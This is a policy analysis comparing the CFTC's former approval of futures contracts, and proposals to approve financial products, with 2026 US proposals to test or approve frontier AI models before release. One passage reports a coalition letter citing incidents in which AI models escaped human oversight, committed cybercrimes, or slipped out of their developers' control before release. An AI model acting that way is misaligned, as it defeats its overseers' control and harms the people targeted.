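Posner and Weyl anticipated this objection and gave two answers. The first is that financial losses are less vivid than birth defects or early deaths, so politicians gain less by grilling the officials responsible. This is not very convincing after a crisis that cost many people their homes. The second is that wrongly rejecting a financial product does less harm than wrongly rejecting a drug, because people can already hedge quite well. They point to contracts on American house prices, which they consider among the most promising recent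 inventions in finance. The contracts opened for trading in 2006, but traders took positions worth only $612 million in the first year and a half, and the market then shrank. One failed product is weak evidence, though, and this answer would not help a regulator in a field where new products are often very valuable.

Officials may also feel pressure to approve too much. Reason Foundation's *A Financial Products Agency is a Bad Idea* predicts that they would be lenient with Wall Street in the hope of working there later. Posner and Weyl discuss agencies that serve the industry they regulate, but focus on officials who protect established firms from competition. They think this unlikely because most new financial products open new markets, but that argument does not address leniency. Omarova addresses it by giving her public council of outside experts the job of guarding against industry influence.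 The predictions that officials will be too lenient and too strict could also both be right, since an agency might be lenient while prices rise and severe after a crash.

Cochrane adds that a vague standard encourages politicians to interfere and leaves a rejected firm with no way to prove its product useful. Posner and Weyl later moved somewhat closer to his position. They proposed that the law strictly limit what financial regulators may consider, and that the government set a standard dollar value for reducing the chance of a crisis. They agreed with the CFTC's ban on contracts on the 2012 presidential election, but complained that the agency gave no economic reason for treating them as worse than bets on how much share prices will swing, which it allowed.

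### Products that change after approval

The policy scholar Roger Pielke (2012) rejects the comparison with drugs in *Why Regulation of Financial Innovation Cannot Follow an FDA Model*, because no trial can isolate a financial product's effects on society. He quotes *The Economist*, which argued that products seldom do harm when they are new. Trouble comes later, when a product has changed and spread so far that its failure would matter, and many products never reach that point. On this view, regulators should watch the market and act when a product becomes dangerous.

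Pielke gives the example of catastrophe models, which insurers use to estimate their losses from disasters. He thinks whether such a model is good or bad depends on how insurers use it, and he says the only check is a cursory review by a Florida commission.

The danger Pielke describes may appear only after the period covered by the short- to medium-term forecasts that Posner and Weyl would rely on. Even within that period, the forecasts could be far off. Posner and Weyl admit that officials would have overestimated both the benefits and the harms of the house price contracts, though they think approval would still have been the right decision.

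Omarova's scheme offers a better answer by requiring firms to keep reporting on how customers use a product. She also suggests making firms estimate their sales in advance and apply again if they exceed the estimate. A product that changed or spread would then come back to the regulator. This meets much of Pielke's objection, but by adding the monitoring he asked for, which makes the first review less important. His argument is strongest against a system that reviews a product only once, before sale.

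### What would regulators have done in 1998?

Reason Foundation considers what would have happened if the agency had existed before the crisis. In 1998, when lending to risky home buyers began to pick up, few people understood the danger. By 2004 the Federal Reserve's leaders knew about the housing bubble, but they either thought the risk was small or did not think they should step in. An official who argued in 2002 that too much money was going into housing would have faced overwhelming political pressure, because the government wanted more people to own homes.

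Posner and Weyl could reply that the agency did not have to foresee the crash. They argue that a well-run agency would have refused the CDOs that let investors bet on whether many borrowers would default together. Before such products existed, they say, hardly anyone had a significant risk of that kind to hedge. An official could have worked this out in 1998 without any opinion about house prices. A usefulness test has an advantage over a safety test here, because it can stop a dangerous product that everyone believes is safe.

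But the officials would have needed the confidence to apply the test. Posner and Weyl themselves recount a 1994 speech by the Nobel laureate Merton Miller, who argued that derivatives markets would police themselves and cited the top credit ratings of the dealers' subsidiaries. His views became the conventional wisdom, so an agency founded in 1998 would probably have hired economists who shared them.

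Officials who followed the test strictly could also have made the opposite mistake of refusing a useful product. The agency Posner and Weyl proposed would probably have refused share options, but they think these options may now do more good than harm, partly because option prices show policymakers how much the market expects share prices to move.

Omarova's test might have approved the loan-backed securities that fed the crisis, because she accepts that turning loans into securities has a valid purpose when it frees a bank to lend more to households and businesses. She suggests a presumption against multilayered products, such as CDOs that invest in other CDOs, which would have caught some of the worst products. But she drew that lesson from the crisis, so officials in 1998 would not have had it.

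### Old contracts that cause runs

In his last paragraph, Cochrane identifies the products he considers dangerous as short-term debt, demand deposits (bank accounts from which customers can withdraw money at any time) and some arrangements between securities dealers and their clients. Posner and Weyl's test would not pick these out, because people do not open bank accounts to gamble. Cochrane worries that these contracts encourage people to rush to pull their money out.

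Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1,000 each. It has $10,000 in cash and has lent out the other $90,000. The loans are sound, but in a hurried sale they would fetch only $63,000. Everyone gets paid if they all wait, but if they all come at once, the bank can raise only $73,000 and the last 27 people in line get nothing. So a depositor who merely suspects that others will run has good reason to run first, which weakens the bank and gives the next depositor a reason to follow. Hurried sales can also spread the panic by pushing down the value of similar loans at other banks. Cochrane thinks the 2008 crisis was such a run on shadow banks, firms that borrow and lend much as banks do but without insured deposits.

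Posner and Weyl's proposed agency would exempt financial products already on sale. In *Against Casino Finance*, they say that preventing runs also takes other rules, such as capital requirements for banks. They also argue that the 2008 financial crisis would have been milder if only people with something to insure had been able to buy credit default swaps. That is plausible, because fear of hidden losses can start a run. But approval would then only supplement bank regulation, and preventing runs would still depend heavily on the other rules.

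The objection is a bigger problem for Omarova because she presents approval as a way to prevent crises, yet one version of her scheme would explicitly exempt traditional deposits and loans. Her account of complexity suggests a reply, which is that simpler products would help lenders see which firms hold the losses. Even so, an agency that reviewed only new products could decide every case correctly and still fail to prevent a run on the old ones.

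## How the United States approved futures contracts, and why it stopped

For about 26 years from 1974, an American exchange could not open trading in a new futures contract until the CFTC had reviewed its purpose and its terms. In these reviews, officials judged in advance what people would use a new financial product for, which the critics of 2012 doubted officials could do.

The approval system grew out of complaints about gambling in grain. Futures trading began in Chicago in the 1860s, and by the early twentieth century farmers were lobbying Congress against speculators and "bucket shops", firms that took customers' bets on grain prices without placing orders on an exchange. In the 1920s Congress confined grain futures to exchanges that the government had designated. It later added other commodities, including livestock and frozen orange juice in 1968, according to *The Commodity Exchange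 Act* (1997), a report by GAO, which audits government programs for Congress. In 1974 Congress extended the law to futures on almost anything and created the CFTC to enforce it. From then on, futures could legally be traded only on a designated exchange, which needed approval for each new contract.

### A test that Congress dropped and the CFTC restored

The House of Representatives passed a bill in 1974 with an explicit economic purpose test. An exchange would have had to show that people who produced, traded or used the commodity could reasonably be expected to hedge with the contract or to base their own prices on it. The industry objected that it was hard to predict how a new product would be used. In response, the Senate substituted a vaguer test, under which the exchange had to show that trading would not be "contrary to the public interest".

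The Senate's wording became law, but the members of Congress who reconciled the two bills wrote in their report that this wording included the idea behind the House's test. As Omarova recounts, the new CFTC took this to mean that every contract had to pass both tests.

The industry's objection was reasonable, and Cochrane made much the same point 38 years later. The CFTC dealt with it by setting a low bar. Its guideline required an exchange to show that businesses could reasonably be expected to use the contract for hedging or pricing more than occasionally. It did not require hedgers to outnumber speculators. For the hazelnut contract, officials would have asked whether growers and chocolate makers were likely to use it regularly, and they could have found out by talking to a few dozen of them.

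The CFTC's experience is good evidence that officials can apply a modest usefulness test for decades, but much weaker evidence that they could weigh a product's useful purposes against its use for betting, as the proposals by Posner and Weyl and by Omarova would both require.

### What an exchange had to show

Much of an application concerned the contract's terms, because badly chosen terms make a market easy to manipulate. Suppose traders have sold contracts for a million pounds of October hazelnuts, to be delivered in a town whose warehouses hold only 200,000 pounds. One buyer of the contracts quietly buys those nuts too. In October the sellers owe him hazelnuts and have few other places to get them, so they pay what he asks to cancel the contracts. The October price jumps to $3 while hazelnuts elsewhere still cost $1, and the sellers who lose money include growers who sold contracts to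 protect themselves.

The law therefore required delivery at a place with enough ordinary trade for prices there to reflect the commodity's general value. Sellers could then buy what they needed to deliver, and buyers could resell what they received. The place also needed official inspectors. The exchange had to justify its delivery points and the price differences between grades, and explain any departure from normal trade practice. It generally had to support all this with economic data, not just expert opinion.

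Officials also examined the exchange itself, and could refuse a new contract if they doubted that the exchange could watch for manipulation in it. Omarova later proposed a similar institutional capacity test for banks. The CFTC invited public comments on applications, and it had to give the Treasury and the Federal Reserve at least 45 days to comment on any futures contract based on US government debt.

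It is hard to establish how much good the review did. In 1999 the CFTC defended it by arguing that good contract design was the best deterrent to manipulation. James Bowe, president of the New York Board of Trade, replied that watching the market deterred manipulation better, and that neither the CFTC's review nor the public comments typically found problems in a contract. But an exchange that knows officials will check its delivery terms has a reason to get them right before it applies, so a review may prevent faults even if it finds few.

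### The gunboat in the harbor

The CFTC could order an exchange to change a contract's terms to help prevent manipulation or abnormal price movements. Congress required the agency to first notify the exchange and give it 75 days to correct the problem, then give a second notice and offer a hearing. By 1989 the CFTC had never formally used this power, but a legal treatise from that year, which Omarova quotes, compared it to a "gunboat in the harbor" that encouraged exchanges to rethink their contracts.

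The CFTC used its power to change the terms of existing contracts in the 1990s, against the Chicago Board of Trade's long-standing corn and soybean futures. According to the CFTC's own timeline, it told the exchange in December 1996 that the delivery terms no longer did enough to prevent manipulation. It ordered new terms in November 1997, and in May 1998, almost 17 months after the dispute began, it approved an alternative that the exchange had drawn up.

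The corn and soybean case supports Pielke's argument that trouble often comes after a product has been on sale for years. The contracts' terms had become outdated, and no review before the first trade could have prevented that. It helped that the CFTC kept its authority over the terms after trading began.

Outright refusals are harder to find. The clearest one came from a different agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). A 1982 law gave the SEC a veto over futures on stock indexes that covered too narrow a group of companies. The SEC used it once, in December 1997, to block contracts on two Dow Jones indexes, one of transport companies and one of utilities. A court overturned the veto, and the CFTC approved the contracts in October 1999.

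The same law banned futures on the shares of single companies. The former CFTC chairman who negotiated the ban with the SEC said in 1999 that he had meant it to last only until the two agencies settled the SEC's concerns. The agencies could not agree on which of them should regulate these futures, and the ban was still in force 17 years after the law passed (GAO, *The Commodity Exchange Act*, 1999).

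Approval did not prevent arguments about harm either. After the stock market crash of 1987, the SEC and the New York Stock Exchange blamed trading in stock index futures for making share prices more volatile. The CFTC's review was a poor way to find out in advance whether the futures would have that effect, because it focused mainly on commercial use and manipulation. Omarova acknowledges that the system never directly targeted systemic risk.

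She also finds it hard to tell how rigorously the CFTC did its job. A few powerful exchanges dominated the industry and had regulatory duties of their own, so officials were used to working with them and may have preferred informal discussion to formal orders. The small number of public disputes could equally mean that exchanges feared the CFTC and withdrew bad proposals early or that the CFTC let most proposals through.

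### A year, then ten days

From 1983 the CFTC generally had up to a year to decide on a contract. In 1997, after complaints from the exchanges, it created a fast track. Certain contracts were approved automatically after ten days unless the CFTC objected, and most others after 45 days. The ten-day track was open to contracts settled in cash but not to those that required delivery, presumably because delivery terms gave manipulators more opportunities.

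The best figures on new contracts come from an August 1999 hearing, published as the House Committee on Agriculture's *Review the Commodity Futures Trading Commissions' Authority to Provide U.S. Futures Exchanges* (1999). CFTC staff reported that the agency had approved 201 new contracts from 1996 through 1998, or about 67 a year. The exchanges had not opened trading in 46 of them. The other 155 began trading an average of 87 days after approval, and only 29 began within ten days.

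The staff offered these figures as evidence that approval rarely delayed a contract, but they did not say how many applications the CFTC had refused or how long its reviews had taken. The approval system may itself have caused part of the 87-day wait, because an exchange that cannot predict when approval will come may put off training brokers and signing up traders until it has the decision.

An average also doesn't show how long approval took for the contracts where speed matters most. Jerrold Salzman, a lawyer for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, told the committee that the CFTC had taken 357 days to approve a new kind of contract on short-term interest rates. Meanwhile, thousands of equivalent contracts were trading every day on an electronic system in Europe. Salzman said of original contracts, "The cleverer it is, the longer it takes to get approved," but he credited the CFTC with speeding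 up routine applications.

The delay also helped imitators. The CFTC published each application, so rivals could study a new contract while its inventor waited for approval. Once the contract was approved, they could get a copy through review in ten days. A drug company usually has a patent to protect it during the FDA's review, but the exchanges spoke as if they had no similar protection. Bowe added that competitors could use the public comment period to delay a contract for reasons unrelated to manipulation.

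Nobody worked out whether the benefits justified such delays. GAO found that the exchanges would have kept some of the CFTC's rules voluntarily but had not specified which, so no one could tell from their complaints how much regulation cost them. The benefits were even harder to measure because they were largely frauds and manipulations that did not happen.

### Rivals that needed no approval

By the 1990s the exchanges were competing with banks that sold derivatives privately. A company worried about interest rates could buy a future on an exchange or get much the same protection by signing a swap with a bank. The CFTC had to approve the future before anyone could trade it, but the bank and its client could sign a swap without that approval.

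Swaps were legally vulnerable, though, because the law did not define a future, and courts had described futures broadly enough that a judge might rule that a swap was one. The swap would then be illegal and unenforceable because it had not been traded on an exchange. In 1992 Congress gave the CFTC power to remove this risk, and in January 1993 the agency exempted most swaps from nearly all its rules. The exemption applied only if the parties were institutions or wealthy individuals, negotiated the main terms themselves, considered each other's ability to pay, and traded outside any exchange-like system.

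That same year, two exchanges asked for similar freedom in markets restricted to sophisticated traders. In 1995 the CFTC offered them a three-year trial with much less relief than they wanted, and no exchange took part. The exchanges thought it unfair that a bank could sell a product freely when they could not. Their complaint was fair, but Congress could have treated the two markets alike by regulating swaps more strictly.

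The exchanges also pointed to competition from abroad. Foreign exchanges' share of the world's futures trading rose from 21 percent in 1986 to 58 percent in 1998, according to GAO. But foreign exchanges had started from a small base and were copying products that Americans had invented. Over the same period, with the approval system in force throughout, the number of contracts traded on American exchanges more than tripled, from 216 million to 707 million a year. Financial futures also grew up under the approval system. Including currencies, they made up nearly 70 percent of American trading by 1998, whereas in 1975 farm products had made up almost 80 percent. So it is hard to argue that approval stifled the industry, although individual exchanges may well have lost some business because of it.

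Foreign rules were also sometimes stricter than they looked. David Spears, the CFTC's acting chairman, told the House committee that British exchanges didn't need formal approval to list a contract, but that British regulators said the exchanges never listed one without informal approval. Bowe thought the difference still mattered, because the British discussions were private and revealed nothing to competitors.

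### The repeal

Brooksley Born, who wanted stricter regulation of derivatives, stepped down as chair of the CFTC in June 1999. The agency then began allowing more foreign exchanges to put trading terminals in the United States. On June 25, the country's three largest futures exchanges, two in Chicago and one in New York, petitioned the CFTC to let them list new contracts without approval.

In July the CFTC proposed a compromise. During a two-year trial, an exchange could start trading a contract a day after notifying the agency, as long as it applied for approval within 45 days. The exchanges welcomed this as a first step but doubted it would work. Mark Young, who represented the Chicago Board of Trade, asked why any firm would buy a contract that the CFTC might change or forbid while the firm still held it. The same objection applies to the provisional approval that Posner and Weyl suggested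 in 2012. If cautious hedgers wait for the final decision, the trading that officials observe before then will come mostly from speculators.

The CFTC soon gave up the compromise. In November 1999 it began letting exchanges list contracts by certifying that the contracts complied with the law. President Clinton signed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act on December 21, 2000. The Act wrote the agency's new approach into law without significant change, according to the CFTC's *A New Regulatory Framework for Trading Facilities, Intermediaries and Clearing Organizations* (2001). Approval became voluntary, and an exchange that obtained it could advertise it. Contracts still had to be hard to manipulate, but exchanges no longer had to prove an economic purpose before trading began.

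Omarova thinks the system was repealed so easily because its goal was easy to dispute. Drug companies also complain about delay, but few politicians would abolish a review that protects lives. Preventing excessive speculation has no such appeal, and the exchanges could argue that approval made American markets less competitive, which is also a matter of public interest. The repeal attracted little public attention. Her explanation is persuasive, though the regulator's own change of mind must have helped. By the time Congress voted, the CFTC had already made approval optional and was recommending that it stay that way.

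### Did the repeal cause the boom in private derivatives?

Private derivatives grew from $95.2 trillion in 2000 to $592 trillion in 2008, according to figures the Bank for International Settlements collects from central banks. These are notional amounts, the sums used to calculate payments. If two firms swap interest payments on $1 million, the notional amount is $1 million, even if only a few thousand dollars change hands. The totals therefore greatly overstate the money at risk, but they are a fair guide to how fast the market grew.

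The boom came soon after contract approval ended, but most of these products had never needed the CFTC's approval, so ending the review of exchange contracts could not have released them. The figures cover the whole world, and in the United States swaps had been exempt since 1993. The market had already reached $69.9 trillion by June 1998.

The private market grew faster after 2000, by about 26 percent a year, compared with about 13 percent a year between mid-1998 and the end of 2000. If slow approval had been driving customers to the private market, as the exchanges had said, faster listing should have brought some of them back.

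Another part of the 2000 Act is a likelier cause of this acceleration. In 1998, under Born, the CFTC asked the public whether its exemption for swaps was still appropriate. The Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC feared that merely asking would cast doubt on existing contracts, and Congress temporarily barred the CFTC from making new rules on swaps. The 2000 Act then removed most swaps between large institutions from the agency's jurisdiction, so dealers no longer had to worry that a court would cancel their contracts or that a future chairman would tighten the rules. This change was probably only one of several causes, since much of the growth took place outside the United States.

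For anyone designing an approval law, the 1993 exemption matters more than the end of the approval system for exchanges in 2000. The exemption let banks privately offer contracts that exchanges could offer only with permission. Keeping the old system for exchanges after 2000 would therefore have done almost nothing about the credit default swaps that worried regulators in 2008.

### Bets on elections and football

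Exchanges have since used self-certification to list a very different product, the event contract, which pays a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Exchanges that specialize in these contracts are called prediction markets. Some event contracts have obvious commercial uses, such as one that pays a builder if a hurricane strikes. A contract on the winner of a football match would probably have had trouble passing the old test, because few businesses regularly need to hedge that risk.

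The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 restored a small part of the old public interest test for event contracts. The CFTC can bar an event contract that it finds contrary to the public interest if the contract involves illegal activity, terrorism, assassination, war or gaming. It used this power to ban contracts on the 2012 presidential election. Under the old system, an exchange had to justify a contract before trading could begin, whereas now the agency has to single out a contract and make the case against it. The Act also leaves "gaming" undefined, so exchanges can argue that a contract on an election or a match doesn't involve gaming.

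An agency that must pick out objectionable contracts needs time to read the filings, and there are now a great many. *CFTC 'streamlines' self-certification process amid prediction boom* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes an "explosion" of self-certifications over two years and attributes it to a shift in regulatory policy. In June 2026 the CFTC began letting exchanges submit one set of documents for several closely related contracts, which spares exchanges and the agency duplicate paperwork. Markets Media's *CFTC Streamlines Product Self-Certification Process* (2026) reports that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, cited the "rapid rise of numerous new and innovative products". The agency also proposed its first formal rule for prediction markets that month, according to Unchained's *CFTC warns exchanges against template style self certifications for event contracts*.

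By late July the CFTC was warning exchanges not to bundle contracts that were too different. Some had filed broad templates covering many possible contracts, with different events, data sources and settlement methods. *CFTC Cracks Down on Prediction Market Contract Shortcuts* explains that this made it hard for regulators and traders to tell how each contract would pay and whether someone could manipulate the data behind it. Exchanges may still certify contracts together if they use the same price sources, formulas and settlement procedures. Officials once had the same concern about manipulation with delivery points for corn, but under self-certification they may not address it until trading has begun.

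The CFTC has gone back to asking exchanges to submit some new products for review first. In May 2026 it approved a bitcoin perpetual contract, which is a futures contract with no expiry date. According to Cleary Gottlieb's *The Market That Never Sleeps*, exchanges may now certify similar contracts themselves if they are based on bitcoin or comparable digital assets with large, active markets. But PolicyRisk's *CFTC Greenlights Bitcoin Contracts That Never Expire* notes that the agency wants perpetual contracts on farm products, precious metals or shares to go through its voluntary approval procedure, case by case. An exchange that certified one of these itself would be going against the agency's stated wishes.

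## The case for approving frontier models before deployment

The idea of approving AI models before release reached Congress in May 2023, six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told a Senate subcommittee that AI systems should pass a safety review like the FDA's before companies deploy them widely, and that an agency should monitor them afterwards and have the power to recall them. At the same hearing, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested an agency that would license the most capable systems and could revoke those licenses. That September, senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for a licensing law, with an independent body to administer it. Congress did not pass such a law, and companies continued to release models when they judged them ready.

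Advocates made the case again in 2026, when they could point to much more capable models. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the government should require a review of every frontier model and keep any model that fails off the market. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), lists six conditions that any federal law should meet, including tests before a model reaches the public.

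### Harm that a recall cannot undo

Sexton worries mainly about misuse, such as a criminal using a model to develop a biological weapon or carry out a sophisticated cyberattack. He accepts that such catastrophes are still theoretical, but says the abilities behind them already exist, especially in hacking. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, wrote to Senate leaders about the further danger that a model may do harm without being told to. They cited recent incidents in which models escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes.

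Advocates want frontier models checked before release because withdrawing a model afterward may be too late. Recalling a car with bad brakes prevents further crashes, but withdrawing a model would not remove a virus that someone had already made with its help. This reasoning applies only to harms that are both very large and hard to reverse. If a model gives bad tax advice, the company can correct it a week later and compensate its customers, so there is little reason to delay the release. Most of the 2026 proposals therefore cover a small number of models and a short list of disasters.

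The letter also mentions incidents in which companies lost control of models they had not yet released. A rule that applied only at release would come too late to prevent such incidents, so the groups want someone to examine models before internal use as well. That would go further than the approval of drugs or futures, where the law mostly governed sales to outsiders.

Advocates also doubt that a developer has enough reason to be careful, because it would not bear the full cost of a disaster. Suppose a company worth $200 billion can earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model now instead of testing it for three more months, but the early release adds a 1-in-1,000 chance of a disaster costing $2 trillion. The expected cost to society is $2 billion, four times what the company gains. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $200 million, and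 the early release looks profitable. Omarova made the same point about banks.

The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real chance of such a disaster. The example also leaves out what customers gain by getting the model three months sooner. But the argument depends only on the possibility of damage far beyond what the company could pay for, which is hard to deny if the dangers Sexton describes are real.

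### Companies that write their own rules

A developer knows far more about its model than anyone outside the company. The coalition complains in its letter that neither the public nor lawmakers have meaningful insight into what the most advanced models can do or whether companies keep their own safety promises. Under an approval rule, a developer would have to produce the evidence before it could release a model.

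Developers can already submit models to CAISI for testing, and Sexton thinks most developers are responsible and cooperative. But they can stop submitting models at any time, and he considers CAISI's $15 million budget too small for systematic testing. He wants Congress to provide at least $100 million a year, which would still be small compared with what developers spend on training.

Companies also mostly decide for themselves how much danger is acceptable. The leading developers have published safety frameworks, which describe the tests they will run and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. According to ARI, each of the three leading developers has retreated from its own commitments or worked around them over the past two years, and no outside standard prevented this.

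A company may change a safety rule in good faith. Developers wrote their early frameworks before anyone knew much about the models they would cover, and some of those rules probably deserved to change. ARI's argument is stronger as a point about who should decide, because a company racing its rivals is badly placed to judge whether its own rule was too strict.

Sexton also argues that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public, and that AI should be no different. Medicines and nuclear power plants do need the government's permission. But American carmakers certify for themselves that a new car meets federal safety standards, and regulators step in later if it doesn't. Car safety regulation is therefore closer to the CFTC's current system for futures, and a better precedent for self-certification than for approval.

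Sexton's last argument is that the government already blocks models, but without a proper procedure. In June 2026 it used an export order to cut off access to Anthropic's Fable 5, and he wants settled criteria to replace such decisions. His plan would keep a model that fails its review off the market, which amounts to a limited veto, although he denies wanting to give officials a "standing veto". Refusals would expire after a set time and be reversible where possible, and officials would explain them as openly as they could. He would also let trusted defenders of critical infrastructure use a new model first, so that a hospital could repair its software before thieves got the same tool.

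### Five plans compared

The 2026 proposals differ widely in how much power they would give the government. In June OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law. Khan (2026) examines it clause by clause in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology. In July Senator Mark Warner introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). By September Senate negotiators were working on another bill. They had not published its text, but *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes the terms that Reuters learned from people close to the talks.

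| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | When | Who can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexton's plan | Frontier models, defined by amount of training and by capability | CAISI or a licensed private auditor | Before release, and continuing afterwards | The reviewer |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Those with the most advanced capabilities | Under negotiation | No published timetable | The government, though the company could go to court |
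| FRONTIER Act | Those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | The developer, plus a private auditor for the largest firms | Developer's report by release day; auditor's reports at least every six months | The Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order |
| Secure A.I. Development Act | Those that could do well at tasks posing a serious national risk | The National Security Agency | Access 21 days before release | Nobody, if the developer has given access |
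| OpenAI's blueprint | Frontier models, with the threshold left open | CAISI | Before release, with a deadline for CAISI | Nobody |

Only Sexton's plan is approval in Carpenter and Ezell's sense, with permission depending on test results. Anthropic's proposal of June 2026 comes close. As Khan describes it, the company wants models tested the way the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse deployments that fail. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the company's bill would apply only when 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage were at stake.

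It is unclear whether the Senate draft would amount to approval. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and it would let the government block models it judged unsafe. But the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government should have, and they disagreed about who should run the tests. Both points matter more than the power to block, because a government that could block a model but had no right to test it would depend on the developer to reveal the danger.

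### Tests that need no answer

OpenAI's blueprint would make CAISI evaluate each covered model before release, but CAISI could not stop the release even if it found a serious danger. The decision would stay with the developer, who could go ahead without a result if CAISI missed its deadline. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

Such an evaluation could still have some effect, because the blueprint would keep developers liable for severe harm and give no blanket protection to those that followed the rules. A company that released a model after CAISI had warned it in writing would struggle to defend itself in court. But Khan points out that the blueprint treats liability as a single principle and leaves others to turn it into a workable standard. The plan is also milder than Altman's 2023 proposal for an agency that could revoke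 licenses.

Warner's July bill would require a developer to give the National Security Agency the model itself, including its trained parameters and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. The agency would set up a secure test-bed where companies that run critical infrastructure could try the model against their own systems. It would then offer the developer nonbinding guidance.

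A developer that failed to provide access would face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. The minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which a leading developer could easily afford. The Attorney General would first have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over for testing. Oddly, the fine would run for as long as the model was on the market without the agency's guidance, although the bill calls that guidance voluntary and sets no deadline for it. But a developer that gave access on time would not have to wait for the guidance.

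A separate bill of Warner's, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, would set up an AI Safety Board and provide for 45 days of access before release. That is more than twice as long, and the extra weeks could matter for a complicated model. Officials would learn more with longer access, but they would need a separate power to refuse release in order to act on what they learned.

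Hawley and Blumenthal, who proposed licensing in 2023, have since sponsored a bill centered on reporting. *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025) describes a Department of Energy program to which developers would have to submit information before deploying an advanced system. The fine for breaking the law would be at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, so this duty would be much more expensive to ignore than Warner's.

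### Auditors and emergency orders

The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed of the bills, would require large developers to register, publish a safety framework and follow it. They would also have to publish a report on each new model's risks, but could do so on the day of release. The bill would not require anyone to approve a model, or any government agency to test one, before release.

The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to hire a private auditor licensed by the Commerce Department. The auditor would judge whether the firm's safeguards were adequate and recommend corrections. The firm would then have 14 days to explain what it had done or planned to do, and the auditor would have seven more days to say whether that was enough. The bill sets a fine for failing to reply but none for refusing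 to make the corrections, although the department could write rules on when corrections are mandatory.

If the auditor found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model for up to 45 days under a provisional order, and for up to 90 days at a time under a final one. Either order could cover training and internal use as well as deployment, which partly addresses the coalition's concern about unreleased models. A firm that disobeyed could face a fine of up to $10 million a day, and individuals who willfully disobeyed could go to prison.

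These powers are strong, but the Secretary would have to act to use them. If the developer asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order. Omarova would instead put the burden of proof on the seller. The difference matters most when the evidence is thin, because the FRONTIER Act would leave a model with uncertain dangers on the market, while a rule like Omarova's would keep it off.

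The bill would also bar all officials, including the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. This would give developers the predictability that Sexton wants for them, but he objects that the bill never requires anyone to decide, before a model is released, whether to block it. An auditor that reports every six months may well report after the release, although it would have to report within seven days of concluding that a change in a model had undermined its earlier findings.

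Sexton thinks private auditors would be further from the White House than an agency and might work faster, but he sees a risk that they would become rubber stamps because the developers would pay them. Banks likewise paid the agencies that gave top credit ratings to many of the bonds that failed in 2008. ARI would have the government do the checking at first, since the private market hardly exists yet, and gradually hand over the work if good auditors emerge. Khan points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so a government team could be quicker and more independent than a new industry.

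### Where the bills stood after the elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. On September 29 Warner asked the Senate to pass the 45-day access bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Senator Ted Cruz objected, according to Warner's office, and Warner promised to keep trying (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). One objection is little evidence of how the other senators would have voted.

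Cruz was also running the talks on the negotiators' draft with the Republican leader John Thune and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Those talks had stalled by the same day, and Everett and Gold (2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*) thought it unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election. Two weeks earlier, Hawley and Blumenthal had been pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went to two House committees when it was introduced on July 23 (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*).

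Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse and must be reintroduced. The change of control probably helps mandatory testing. Sen. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, is now in line to replace Cruz as its leader, and Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) covers the principles she announced in October. But a minority of senators can still hold up most bills, and President Trump, whose June order disclaimed mandatory licensing, would have to sign whatever passes.

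### Safe enough, but useful for what?

Omarova would put a financial product through three tests, two of which have clear counterparts in these proposals. Under her institutional capacity test, the seller must have the controls and the record to handle the product. The FRONTIER Act's auditors would similarly examine a developer's governance, risk monitoring and safeguards. The developer's safety framework would also have to cover how it protects its trained parameters from theft.

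Omarova's systemic effects test corresponds to the search for catastrophic risk but is broader. The FRONTIER Act counts only a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If thieves used a model to steal $2 million from each of a thousand towns in unconnected attacks, they would take $2 billion without any single incident coming near the threshold. Omarova's commission could have considered damage that built up across many transactions. OpenAI's blueprint is similarly narrow, and Khan observes that it leaves out fraud, discrimination and lost jobs. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) does promise to address "other AI harms" alongside catastrophes.

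The economic purpose test, which would let Omarova's regulator refuse a product that was harmless but useless, has almost no counterpart in AI proposals. Most of them address only whether a model is safe enough. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish the intended use of each model, but nobody would judge whether that use was worthwhile.

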